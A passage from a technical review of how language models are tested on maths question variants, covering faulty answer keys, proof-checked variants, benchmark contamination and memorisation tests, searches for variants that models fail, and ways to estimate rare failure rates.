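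The truth is probably closer to the other extreme, since all variants of a seed question share the same code. The fault in MATH()'s spinner generator, for example, is in the program itself. But a faulty program may fail only sometimes, such as when a number is odd or when one value doesn't divide another. If 10% of the templates gave a wrong key for half of their values, the average ceiling would be 95%, as Zhou and colleagues found for GSM8K, and the ceiling over ten variants would be about 90%. Their reported error rates don't show whether the wrong keys are scattered or bunched, because the overall share could be the same either way. Finding out would require checking many variants of the same seed questions.

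The rates also come from Zhou and colleagues' own implementation of VarBench. Qian and colleagues had people correct the drafts for their published version, so it may contain fewer errors. Even so, an answer key that is right 99% of the time would cap the worst-case score over ten variants at about 90% if its errors were independent.

### Proving the answer

Zhou and colleagues designed RePro to keep only variants whose answers a computer has proved. RePro uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program checks every step of a proof.

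The language model Qwen3-Max first rewrites a problem with new numbers, a new structure or a new setting, without solving it. It then removes versions that are ambiguous, contradictory or unrealistic. A smaller model translates each remaining problem into a formal statement, which Qwen3-Max compares with the text three times, and all three comparisons must find a match. Another small model makes up to three attempts at a proof, and Lean accepts or rejects each one. Finally, a language model, instructed not to calculate anything itself, copies the answer from the proof and checks that it is what the question asks for.

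In one example, the original question asks for the price per page, in cents, of two 50-page notebooks that cost $5 together. In the variant, a student buys four 80-sheet sketchbooks for $16. The formal statement is that (16 × 100) / (4 × 80) = 5, and Lean confirmed the proof. The answer key is right, but it is the same as the original answer, so a model that had memorised "5 cents" would also get the variant right.

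Lean guarantees only that the formal statement is true. A language model still judges whether that statement means the same as the English text, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore had people check 600 variants from each of the four methods, including RePro, without seeing the proofs or the automatic verdicts. The people agreed with the automatic verdicts on all 2,400 variants.

Making variants this reliable means dropping many problems. RePro kept 88.3% of the GSM8K problems it tried and 59.2% of the MATH problems. Within MATH, it kept 92.2% of problems at the easiest of the five levels and 33.7% at the hardest. It kept none of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition. A problem can be dropped only because the prover fails to find a proof, and the team's prover has just 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one should keep more of the hard problems. For now,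 a benchmark built this way leans towards easy problems, where models are likely to be more consistent.

Some models still scored lower on the variants when the answer keys were correct. On the three easiest levels of MATH, Qwen2-1.5B scored 21.1, 12.0 and 10.5 points lower on the proved versions than on the originals. Llama-3.2-3B scored lower at every level. Some other models improved, and Zhou and colleagues found that the new wording was sometimes clearer. One original question asks what value of x "will give the maximum value" of an expression, and a hasty reader might answer with the maximum itself. The rewritten question asks for what value of x the expression attains its maximum.

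Zhou and colleagues also looked for what the failed variants had in common. The drop had almost no correlation with the change in the size of the largest number (0.01) and a weak one with the length of the new solution (0.17). These results seem to conflict with what Długosz and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and problems, and RePro changes structure and wording along with the numbers. Zhou and colleagues also averaged the drop over all their models, which could hide a strong effect of number size on one of them. Their results suggest that longer solutions make some variants harder, but most of the drop remains unexplained.

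### What Claude got wrong on DynaMath

Questions with figures can become harder in ways that number size doesn't capture. A new value may put two curves close together or move a point off the grid lines. Zou and colleagues read through 169 questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed on DynaMath and assigned each failure to a cause:

| Type of error | Share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| Misreading the figure | 33.1% |
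| Faulty reasoning | 26.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 18.9% |
| Invented content | 17.8% |
| Missing knowledge | 3.6% |

The team links the calculation errors to how the generators choose numbers. Textbook writers usually pick numbers that work out neatly, while a program that draws them at random often doesn't. If the team is right, awkward numbers may have contributed to nearly a fifth of the failures, although it didn't test whether Claude would have managed with neater ones.

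When a model misreads a figure, as GPT-4o did with the V-shaped graph, we learn little about whether it knows the method. Only the 26.6% with faulty reasoning are direct evidence that a model doesn't know the method. Some of the invented content may also be evidence of this, for instance if a model makes up a condition because it doesn't know how to continue without one.

These shares describe Claude's failures in general, not the gap between its average and worst-case scores. The sample has about as many questions as Claude would fail in a single pass through the 501 seed questions, so it probably includes many that Claude would fail in every variant. Those questions lower both scores equally and so don't contribute to the gap. The gap could have a different mix of causes. Misreadings might matter more, since figures are easier to read in some variants than in others, and missing knowledge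 might matter less, since it should affect every variant. To find out, Zou and colleagues would have to classify only the errors on seed questions that Claude solved in some variants and failed in others.

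## Memorised answers or general methods

Chance, harder numbers and wrong answer keys explain some of the marks that models lose on variants. It is tempting to put the rest down to memorisation, but a model can fail a fair variant in several ways. Suppose a question shows a wave that crosses the horizontal axis at x = 3, 7 and 11, and asks for its period, the distance after which the wave repeats. A wave like this crosses the axis twice per period, so the answer is 11 − 3 = 8. A model could get this wrong in at least four ways:

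- It recalls an answer. The standard sine curve has a period of 2π, about 6.28, and the model gives that without using the graph.
- It has a method that works only for familiar values. It doubles the first crossing to the right of zero, which works for a wave that starts at the origin but gives 6 here.
- It has a general method but slips. It subtracts 3 from 11 and gets 7.
- It misreads the question. It takes the last crossing to be at 12 and correctly works out that 12 − 3 = 9.

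Each explanation predicts a different pattern of scores and mistakes.

| Explanation | Original-to-variant drop | Average-to-worst gap | Wrong answers | Repeats of one variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled answer | Large, if the model recalls answers to the originals | None, if the recalled answer is wrong for every variant | The original's answer or a textbook one | Same wrong answer |
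| Method for familiar values only | Some, if the original has familiar values | Yes, because the method works for some variants | Change with the numbers, following a faulty rule | Same variants fail |
| General method with slips | None, if the variants are equally hard | Yes, and it grows with the number of variants | Scattered, often close to the right answer | Results change from run to run |
| Misread question | None, if the variants are equally easy to read | Yes, if only some variants invite the mistake | Right for a different question | Often the same mistake |

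The predictions about repeats assume an ordinary temperature. At a temperature of zero, even a slip tends to recur.

### Recalling the originals widens only the drop

Recalling the answer to an original question raises a model's accuracy only on the originals, so it widens the drop but not the gap. The exception is a recalled answer that is also right for some variants, as in the |x − a| question. Random slips can cause a gap even without contamination.

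Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, showed how large a drop recall can cause. They deliberately contaminated a model by training it on problems from the Putnam, a North American mathematics competition for undergraduates, then tested it on 100 of these problems and on rewritten versions. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the rewritten versions, so the drop between the two grew from 11 points to 47. The model may have learnt some methods, which would explain its better score on the rewritten versions. But 63 of the 100 rewritten problems have the same answer as the original, so recall could explain that too.

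Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a set of maths problems that they had contaminated with part of one of the three versions of UGMathBench.

| Share of one version in the training data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average-to-worst gap, in points | 3.43 | 3.80 | 4.50 | 4.64 |

The gap grows because the model can recall the answer to one version of a problem but still fail another version. However, it grows by only 1.2 points as the share of leaked problems rises from 5% to 20%. The extra 15% of problems leaked in only one version out of three, so recall could raise average accuracy, and with it the gap, by at most 5 points.

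There is no model trained on 0% for comparison. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Xu and colleagues had not contaminated, had a gap of 7.6 points in their main test, larger than any contaminated model's. It was trained differently, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a larger gap need not mean more contamination. If all three versions had leaked, a model that had memorised them perfectly would have had no gap.

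### New names and new numbers

Putnam-AXIOM contains 522 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2023, and Gulati and colleagues wrote generators for 100 of them. One of these problems, from 2011, describes a path that starts at the origin and runs east, north, west, south and so on, with each stretch longer than the last. The solver must count the grid points with coordinates from 0 to 2011 at which no such path can end. The answer is 10,053. One variant changes the letters and raises the limit to 4680, which makes the answer 23,398.

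Both answers follow from the formula 5n − 2, where n is the largest coordinate. A model that can reproduce the argument behind the formula only has to substitute the new value of n to solve the variant, but repeating a memorised 10,053 gives the wrong answer.

Only 37 of the 100 generators change constants like this. The other 63 change just variable names and wording, so the answer stays the same. A model that still recognises one of these problems can answer it from memory. The team's scores combine the two kinds, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from each.

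In the abstract, Gulati and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the originals and lost 19.6 points on the variants. But 41.9% is its score on all 522 problems. On the 100 that have variants, their detailed results show a drop of only 8 points:

| Model | 100 originals | Variants of the same 100 | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 51% | 43% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 24% | 9 |
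| GPT-4o | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 19% | 7% | 12 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 18% | 14% | 4 |

Of the 21 models in the detailed results, 18 did worse on the variants, two did equally well and one improved by a point. The average drop was 4.5 points, a tenth of the drop that deliberate contamination produced. For ten models, the 95% ranges around the two scores did not overlap. However, these ranges come from five runs on the same 100 problems, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

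*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* introduces PutnamGAP, which covers 1,051 Putnam problems and scores renamed variables and changed constants separately. Each problem has four versions with new variable names, which are descriptive phrases such as "populationDensity", strings of unrelated words such as "walnutVioletTerrace", misleading terms such as "primeFieldOrder" for an ordinary real number, or garbled strings such as "xcQ7h2ZfRw9v". A fifth version changes the constants but needs the same solution steps. Three quarters of the problems ask for a proof, and a language model marks the whole argument, so recalling a final answer is not enough.

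| Model | Originals | Descriptive names | Garbled names | New constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | −3.1 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | −1.1 | −4.8 | −14.6 |
| o3 | 51.5% | +1.3 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | −3.5 | −5.1 | −12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | −0.1 | −1.8 | −3.4 |

The changes are in percentage points. With o3's results, one can estimate what a mixture like Putnam-AXIOM's should do. If 37 problems get new constants and 63 get garbled names, the expected drop is

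0.37 × 12.9 + 0.63 × 4.7 = 7.7 points,

which is close to the 8 points that o1-preview lost. The models and the changes differ, so the match may be luck. But it suggests that most of o1-preview's drop came from the 37 problems with new constants.

Recall of published proofs could explain this pattern. A model that recognises a problem can reuse the published proof when only the variable names change, but it has to adapt the proof when the constants change. The smaller loss on garbled names may mean that models sometimes fail to recognise a problem, or that they lose track of a variable called "xcQ7h2ZfRw9v". The team noticed informally that many models recovered when told to restore normal names first. This is consistent with both explanations, because normal names make a problem easier to follow and easier to recognise.

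The variants with new constants may also be harder or faulty. OpenAI's o3 wrote them, and five separate runs of o3 then had to accept each one unanimously, twice in a row. The team calculates that a flawed variant has less than a one in ten billion chance of passing, but this assumes that the checks fail independently, and five runs of the same model are likely to miss the same flaw. People checked only about a tenth of the accepted variants.

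The types of error hardly differed between the versions of a problem. Faulty or invented logic made up about three fifths of the errors in each. If awkward arithmetic were the main reason scores dropped with new constants, the share of arithmetic errors should have risen. But the team had no category for repeating the original answer or proof, so we can't tell from this result whether models were recalling solutions or using a method that works only for familiar values. PutnamGAP also has only one version of each problem with new constants, so it can't be used to measure the gap between average and worst-case scores across such versions.

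### What the wrong answers show

When a model fails because it recalls a memorised answer, that answer should appear among its wrong answers. Zou and colleagues found an example in a DynaMath question that shows a wave and asks for its period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always answered 2π, even when the graph showed a period of π or 4π.

Such fixed answers made up only seven (4.1%) of the 171 questions that Claude got wrong. Even if Claude had solved all ten variants of seven more seed questions, its worst-case accuracy would have risen by just 1.4 points, compared with the 29.5-point gap between its average and worst-case scores. The count may be somewhat low, since a fixed answer is sometimes right by luck, but recall could be the main cause of the gap only if the true count were many times higher.

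An answer of 2π also does not imply that the test question leaked. Any trigonometry textbook gives 2π as the period of sine, so a model can memorise this answer without ever seeing DynaMath or its sources.

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for recalled answers on a larger scale by reversing problems. The GSM8K question about the robe asks how many bolts of fibre it takes in total, given 2 bolts of blue and half as much white, and the answer is 3. A reversed version would give the total as 3 and ask how many bolts are blue. A model that has memorised the original might still answer 3 instead of 2.

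This was rare across 20 open models. They gave the original answer in 2.9% of responses to reversed MATH-500 problems, 1.4% for GSM8K, 0.4% for problems from the 2025 AIME competition, and 0.2% for AgentCoMa, a newer benchmark that mixes maths with common sense. Zhao and colleagues point out that the rate tends to be lower for newer benchmarks, which is consistent with models recalling answers, because they have had less chance to see those benchmarks.

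But there are other explanations for the higher rates. A reversed problem has to include the original answer, so a confused model could copy it from the question. Coincidences are also more likely in GSM8K, where many answers are small whole numbers, than in the AIME, where they range from 0 to 999. The team's simpler method, which blanks out a number and adds a new question at the end, had the highest rate, at 5.7%. It leaves the original question in the text, so a model that answers that question instead of the new one will produce the original answer without having memorised anything.

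Other wrong answers look more like slips or misreadings. In one UGMathBench problem, o1-mini had to find how long $3,100 takes to grow to $7,000 at 1% a year, compounded twice a year. It set up the right equation but miscalculated a logarithm and answered 81.56 years instead of 81.65. In another, it had to find the interest rate, compounded weekly, that doubles a deposit in 78 weeks. It answered 0.89%, the correct weekly rate, but the answer key gives the annual rate, 46.42%. Xu and colleagues class this as flawed reasoning, though the model may have misunderstood which rate to give. If it misreads every version the same way, it will fail them all, which will lower its average without adding to the gap.

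The cause of a model's errors can also change from one version of a problem to the next. In the sample of 100 problems that o1-mini had failed at least once, it made different types of error in different versions of about 16% of the problems. A single cause, such as memorisation, is a poor explanation when a model miscalculates in one version and sets up the wrong equation in another.

### Traces of the questions in a model

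Wrong answers provide indirect evidence about a model's training data. A more direct test is to give the model the first part of a benchmark question and see whether it can complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used a different test, CoDeC, which measures how well a model predicts the text of a question with and without a few other questions from the same collection as examples. The examples usually improve prediction because they indicate the style of the text, but they are more likely to make prediction worse if the model has memorised the text. CoDeC flags every question that becomes harder to predict when the examples are added.

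| Model | Share of MATH flagged | Share of GSM8K flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2% | 34.9% |
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8% | 78.1% |

Pythia-1.4B's training data predate both benchmarks, so its scores give a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. The other models score much higher, which is good evidence that they have seen a lot of this material. On iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems, none of the five models scored above 1.3%.

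Senatorov and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that much of the MATH test set is solvable by recall, because a model may recognise a question without remembering its answer. Their method also doesn't separate leaked test questions from legitimate training material. Their GSM8K collection has 7,043 problems, but GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so at least 5,700 must come from its public training set.

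Familiarity with the questions doesn't always lead to a drop in score, either. Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote out the MATH question about 2²⁴ from its opening words, scored 59.0% on both the original MATH-500 problems and the versions Zhao and colleagues reversed. The larger Qwen2.5-32B improved from 65.1% to 67.9% on the reversed versions. Zhao and colleagues found that the Qwen models did worse on some reversed problems and better on others, which equal totals can hide. Some reversed problems may also be easier than the originals. Still, the overall scores alone gave no sign that Qwen2.5-7B had seen these questions before.

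Correct answers without any working are also weak evidence of recall. Senatorov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write only the final answer. It got 43% of the MATH problems right, and 49% of the iGSM problems, which it can hardly have memorised. By training on similar problems, it evidently learnt to do some of the working without writing it down.

The same team also made a version of GSM8K that keeps the word problems but gives the four arithmetic operations new meanings, so that "plus" might stand for twice the first number plus three times the second. A model that recalls the published answer therefore gets the problem wrong. Qwen3-4B solved none of these problems when trained to give only the answer, and 37% when trained to write out its steps. But the new operations are also harder than the normal ones, so the scores don't measure how much of a model's ordinary GSM8K result comes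 from recall.

### Recall and reasoning in the same answer

A model may recall some answers and work out others, and it may also combine recall with a general method within a single problem. In the Putnam path problem, it could remember that the forbidden points fill nearly five rows and columns, then count them for a limit of 4680, and it would get every variant right this way. Most people would call that knowing the method, since mathematicians also adapt arguments they remember to new cases.

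The 2²⁴ question shows why a correct answer to an original question is weak evidence of how a model reached it. The number of kinds of perfect power is the number of divisors of the exponent, leaving out 1, which gives 7 for 24. Qwen2.5-7B must have memorised the question, but it may also be able to count divisors. One could test this by changing the exponent to 36, which has nine divisors, so the answer becomes 8. Changing it to 30 would not help, because the answer would still be 7.

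Recall and calculation can also conflict. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the original answer was 20 and the correct answer to the reversed question was −1. The model worked out −1, objected that a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20. The objection is reasonable, and a count of −1 suggests that the question was odd. But 100 − 1 is 99, so the model probably got 20 from somewhere else, perhaps from memory of the original answer or from the reversed question, which also contained the number. Comparing only the final answers would not have shown that the model had also found the correct one.

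A model may also have a method and fail to use it. Okita (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators*, told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to assume that it had mastered a concept. On 67 MATH problems that the model solved between 10% and 50% of the time, the most helpful concept raised its success rate by 21.9 points, compared with 3.9 for an unrelated concept. This gain may reflect luck rather than hidden knowledge, because Okita picked the most helpful of 3 to 15 concepts from ten answers each. With so few answers, the best of eight useless concepts would seem to add about 20 points by luck. The result would be more convincing if the chosen concept had the same effect on a fresh set of answers.

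### Which patterns identify memorisation

If a model can complete a long missing part of a question word for word, that is strong evidence that it has seen the question. The best evidence that it is recalling the answer is that it gives the original answer to variants where that answer is wrong. This counts only if the original answer does not appear in the variant, is not an obvious guess, and turns up more often than it would by chance. Testers could estimate the chance rate by checking how often the model's wrong answers match the answers to other, similar questions.

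A drop in score from originals to variants is weaker evidence of memorisation, because harder or faulty variants also cause a drop. Testers could measure that effect by making variants of problems published after the model's training, since the model can't have memorised the originals. If the same generators produce a clearly larger drop on older problems of equal difficulty, memorisation is the likely explanation. The evidence would be stronger still if the model's score dropped most on the problems whose text it can complete.

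The gap between average and worst-case scores can't show memorisation, however large it is. Repeated failures on the same variant don't help much either, since they could also come from a method that works only for familiar values or from a consistent misreading. Related models also tend to fail the same problems, as Zhao and colleagues found when comparing failures on reversed questions within and between model families. Shared training data could explain this, but so could shared faulty methods. For DynaMath, the evidence for recall consists of a handful of fixed answers and cases such as |x − a|, which is far too little to explain a gap of nearly 30 points.

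## Searching for the variants a model fails

The shrimp question in GSM-Symbolic has 2,096 possible sets of numbers. If a model failed 20 of them, ten random draws would miss all 20 about 91% of the time, and the model would get full credit. The hardest of ten random variants is therefore often much easier than the hardest one the generator can produce. Testers could try every set of numbers for this template, but templates with more slots can have millions of variants. Some teams now search for the variants a model fails instead.

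### How LPDS chooses variants

Mondorf and colleagues, at Meta and LMU Munich, call their method logic-preserving difficulty scaling, or LPDS. It relies on the idea that a model tends to respond differently to variants it gets wrong than to variants it gets right. For each template, the team collects up to 200 correct responses from the model and measures how far each new response is from them.

One proposed measure, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of words, numbers and symbols that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into another. The other, Mahalanobis distance, is how far the model's internal activity as it writes a response is from the average for correct responses, allowing for how much correct responses vary among themselves.

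Mahalanobis distance identified wrong responses better than perplexity, a standard measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. In comparisons of a wrong and a right response by Llama-3.1-8B to variants of the same GSM-Symbolic template, the wrong one had the larger Mahalanobis distance 80% of the time. Perplexity identified the wrong response only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

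The search runs for 15 rounds, each with four steps:

1. Take the current variants (at first just one) and change one value at a time, such as the cook's name or the number of shrimps. Add some completely random variants.
2. Estimate the difficulty of these candidates from the question text alone. For each current variant, choose 16 candidates to test, about 60% by this estimate and the rest at random.
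3. Have the model answer the chosen candidates and measure the Mahalanobis distance of each response.
4. Keep the 16 variants with the largest distances for the next round.

The second step saves time because the model doesn't have to answer every candidate variant. But its estimate of which variants the model will fail is poor. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked a failed variant above a solved one only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%, so most of the useful guidance comes from the model's responses.

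### What the search found

Mondorf and colleagues ran LPDS on 100 GSM-Symbolic templates and compared it with random sampling of the same number of variants. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy dropped 17.6% from the original questions to the variants LPDS tried, compared with 9.7% for random sampling. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% with LPDS and 2.2% with random sampling. Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest drop under LPDS, at 2.3%. These figures are averages over all the variants tried, so they are not worst-case scores.

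The 16 variants kept in each round were much harder. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's median accuracy on them across the 100 templates was zero.

One template shows how the failures change as the distance grows. A girl writes out an alphabet several times, writes part of it once more, then writes everything again. At a small distance, Qwen-2.5-7B solved a version with the 28 letters of the Arabic alphabet. At a medium distance, it had to add 216, 12 and 228 and got 356 instead of 456. At a large distance, where the girl writes "the alphabet" nine times and then half of it, the model confused the number of letters with the number of repetitions and answered 1,014 instead of 494.

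Unlike the other two, that last version doesn't say how many letters the alphabet has, so the solver has to take the easy but extra step of supplying the 26. A search for difficult variants will also find places where a template is less uniform than its builders intended.

### Could chance explain it?

Over 15 rounds, LPDS can test up to 15 × 16 × 16 = 3,840 variants per template. Suppose a model fails one variant in a thousand, at random. The chance of finding at least one failure among 3,840 variants is 1 − 0.999³⁸⁴⁰, or 98%. If testers gave credit only for templates on which the search found no failure, the model would score about 2%.

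The same objection applies to the zero accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's selected variants. By the end of the sixth round, the search has tried up to about 1,500 variants and kept the 16 with the most unusual responses. If the model failed at random 1% of the time, it would produce about 15 failures, almost enough to make up all 16.

The drops in accuracy are much better evidence, because they count every variant tried, not just those kept. LPDS also chooses each variant before the model answers it. If failures occurred at random, the neighbours of a failed variant would be no harder than other variants, and LPDS would find the same drop as random sampling. Instead, the drop was nearly twice as large as with random sampling for Llama-3.2-3B and four times as large for Qwen-2.5-72B. Raising the share of random candidates from 20% to 60% also weakened the search, lowering Qwen-2.5-32B's error rate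 from 14.5% to 10.6%. The failures therefore seem to cluster among variants that have values in common.

The models answered with greedy decoding (temperature zero), so no failure was caused by an unlucky random choice of words, though some may still be near-ties between one word and another.

Mondorf and colleagues also sorted the variants for each template into 20 groups by distance. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell below 80% by the tenth group and reached 11% in the last. Llama-3.1-70B stayed above 80% up to the sixteenth group and ended at 42%. This gradual decline shows that the results don't depend on a single outlier per template. But it is weaker evidence that some questions are harder than others, because the distance comes from the model's response. A mistake on an easy question may be enough to make the response look unusual, and the question will then count as difficult.

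A model may have a general method even if certain values reliably make it fail. When Długosz and colleagues re-tested Phi-2, for example, it struggled mainly with larger numbers. A search could find such a model's failures simply by moving towards the largest numbers a template permits.

### Training on the failures

The team also used the failed variants to train Llama-3.1-8B. They sorted the variants by distance into three groups of 2,898 and trained a separate copy of the model on each group's worked solutions. They also tried a random mix and ten planned mixtures of the groups.

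| Training variants | Accuracy on all test variants | Accuracy on the hardest test variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.3% | 0% |
| Smallest distances | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| Medium distances | 81.1% | 53.4% |
| Largest distances | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Random mix | 86.2% | 72.9% |
| Best planned mixture | 88.2% | 83.5% |

The untrained model scores zero in the last column because the team included only variants it had failed. Training on the variants with the largest distances worked better than training on those with the smallest, but a random mix beat both overall. The best mixture, which drew half its variants from the largest-distance group, scored only 2 points higher than the random mix. With 990 test variants and ten mixtures to choose from, that lead could easily be luck. Its lead on the hardest variants is larger, but there are only 133 of them.

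The test set contains ten variants from each of 99 templates, and the training variants came from the same templates. The model therefore became more consistent on problems it had practised. This test doesn't measure whether it would also be more consistent on new problems.

### Rewriting the question with a language model

LPDS can only fill the slots in a template. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, present MaSTer, which needs no template. A language model rewrites a question that the target model has solved, and the rewrite is meant to keep the question's meaning and answer. The target model answers the new version, and a second language model checks that the meaning is unchanged and that the target model's answer is wrong. If either condition is not met, the rewriter gets this feedback and produces another version. MaSTer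 makes five attempts in parallel, with up to three rewrites each, and stops when it finds a variant that the target model fails.

Llama-3-8B failed at least one rewrite of 64% of the GSM8K questions it had originally solved. With ten search attempts of five rewrites each, the figure rose to 88%. The model was the same in both tests, so a failure rate from a search means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

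The checking seems reliable, since three graduate-level annotators reviewed 120 of the failures and accepted 117 as valid. But many rewrites do more than change the wording. One GSM8K question asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, when every second glass costs only 60% of that. The answer is $64. The rewritten version adds a $10 vase and tells the solver to ignore its cost. Llama-3-8B calculated $64, then added the vase and answered $74. This is a real failure, but Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this kind separately by adding irrelevant details, such as the small kiwis.

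MaSTer also keeps the original answer, so its failures are poor evidence of memorised answers.

Hou and colleagues tested how much of the failure rate comes from querying the model many times. They asked two models the original questions as many times as MaSTer had queried them, at a temperature of 0.6, and counted the questions with at least one wrong answer.

| Model and benchmark | Repeating the original question | Rewriting it with MaSTer | Accuracy when asked the failed rewrites again |
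| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, GSM8K | 39.3% | 61.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, MATH-500 | 42.0% | 62.7% | 46.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 68.0% | 94.0% | 47.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 88.6% | 41.0% |

Repeating the questions without rewriting them produced failures on more than 60% as many questions as MaSTer did, and nearly 90% as many in one case. The comparison is rough because MaSTer's main test used a temperature of zero. Still, rewriting added 10 to 26 points, so some of the new versions are probably harder for these models.

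When the team asked each failed rewrite five more times, the models got roughly half of the answers right (last column). Hou and colleagues regard this as proof of reproducible weaknesses, but any set of questions chosen because a model failed them once will include some chance errors. A fairer test would also repeat the original questions that the models had failed once and compare the two accuracies.

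Stronger models failed less often. On the 2025 AIME, with GPT-5 as rewriter and checker, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score fell from 87% to 67%, a drop of about six of the 30 problems.

### Failures that survive a vote

Slips matter less when a model answers each variant several times and only its most common answer counts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on about 100,000 variants of each of nine templates based on GSM-Symbolic. The remaining failures were heavily concentrated on a few values.

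In one template, a fraction of a juggler's balls are golf balls, and a fraction of those are blue. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, 82% of the failures occurred when the second fraction was 2/7. In one response, it correctly reduced the problem to 84 × 2/7 but answered 12 instead of 24. Another template gives the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water. When the ratio ended in 1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the question doesn't call for. Variants with such ratios made up 86% of its failures.

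This is stronger evidence that particular variants cause errors than a single failed response would be. It also shows that the errors can have quite different causes, since gpt-oss-20b made a calculation error and Qwen2.5-Math-7B misread the question.

Kim and colleagues use these clusters to estimate a model's overall failure rate, with a margin of error. Their search gradually draws more variants with values that have caused failures, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. If a value normally appears in 10% of variants but the search draws it 50% of the time, each failure with that value counts as one fifth of a failure (10/50). In the most favourable case, random sampling needed 156 times as many model responses to reach the same precision.

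On a template about a fish with smaller fish attached to it, the estimated failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With about 100,000 variants, even gpt-oss-20b would fail around 25. Worst-case scoring over all the variants would therefore give all three models zero, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails more than twice as often as gpt-oss-20b.

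### Certifying a hard type of question

*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) searches for types of question that a model reliably fails, rather than single variants. One type might be arithmetic problems with ten levels of nested calculations. QuickScope draws a new question each time it tests a type, and keeps a range that should contain the model's true error rate on that type. When the bottom of the range passes a chosen threshold, such as 90%, QuickScope certifies the type as hard.

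For a single type chosen in advance, a tester would need 44 failures in a row to be 99% confident that the error rate is above 90%, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 1%. QuickScope needs more because its ranges have to hold for many types at once and whenever the tester stops.

The team gave QuickScope 20,000 calls to GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning turned off, on each of three benchmarks. One of them, DyVal, has 4,440 types of reasoning problem, so spreading the calls evenly would allow only four or five per type. A type with a true error rate of 70% would then have a 24% chance of failing all of its first four questions and looking impossible. QuickScope avoids this by spending most of its calls on the types that look hardest and on those whose error rates are still uncertain. It also counts timeouts and unreadable responses as correct, so that formatting trouble isn't counted as difficulty.

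Lundy and colleagues then retested the top types until each had at least 200 samples. On DyVal and a set of grid puzzles, the model failed more than 99% of questions from QuickScope's top ten types, compared with an average of less than 98% for those chosen by even sampling. The difference was small, but even sampling chose more types that turned out to be only moderately hard.

Most of the hardest DyVal types were simply long calculations, so the team ran a second search that gave more weight to failures on simple problems. Of the top 100 types from this search, 89 had only two or three levels, and just six had also appeared in the first search's top 100. GPT-5.4-nano still failed 91% of questions from the top ten. These types are better evidence of what the model lacks, because problem length is less likely to explain the failures.

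A certificate applies only to the average over a type. It doesn't mean that the model fails every variant, or that types without a certificate are safe.

### Which worst case to report

A random sample of variants is the best basis for comparing models. If every model answers the same ten randomly drawn variants of each seed question, the scores are comparable and have a known margin of error. The number of variants should be reported with the score, because adding variants can only lower a worst-case score.

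Search is more useful to developers who want to find and fix failures, or who expect attackers to choose a question's numbers deliberately to cause them. It is a poor way to rank models because each model gets a different test. When Hou and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the rewrites that the DeepSeek model had failed, it failed only 40% of them. A report of search results should give the number of variants tried, the failure rate for an equal number of random variants, and the results of asking the failed variants again.

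Certification suits decisions about a whole type of question. A school might want to know which topics an AI maths tutor gets wrong so reliably that it should not teach them. To approve a topic, the school would need a guarantee that the tutor rarely fails, which takes many more tests. Showing with 99% confidence that a model fails fewer than 1% of variants takes 459 correct answers in a row.

For models that almost never fail, an estimated failure rate is more informative than any worst-case score. A thorough enough search will find a failure in nearly all of these models, but users still need to know whether to expect one failure in a thousand questions or one in a million.

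## Whether training and newer models close the gap

In 2024, no model solved all ten variants for more than about 35% of DynaMath's seed questions. *InternVL3.5* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models that read images, gives worst-case scores of 60.9% for GPT-5 and 56.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same benchmark. This is a large improvement, but GPT-5 still failed at least one variant of about four in ten seed questions.

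### Two kinds of DynaMath score

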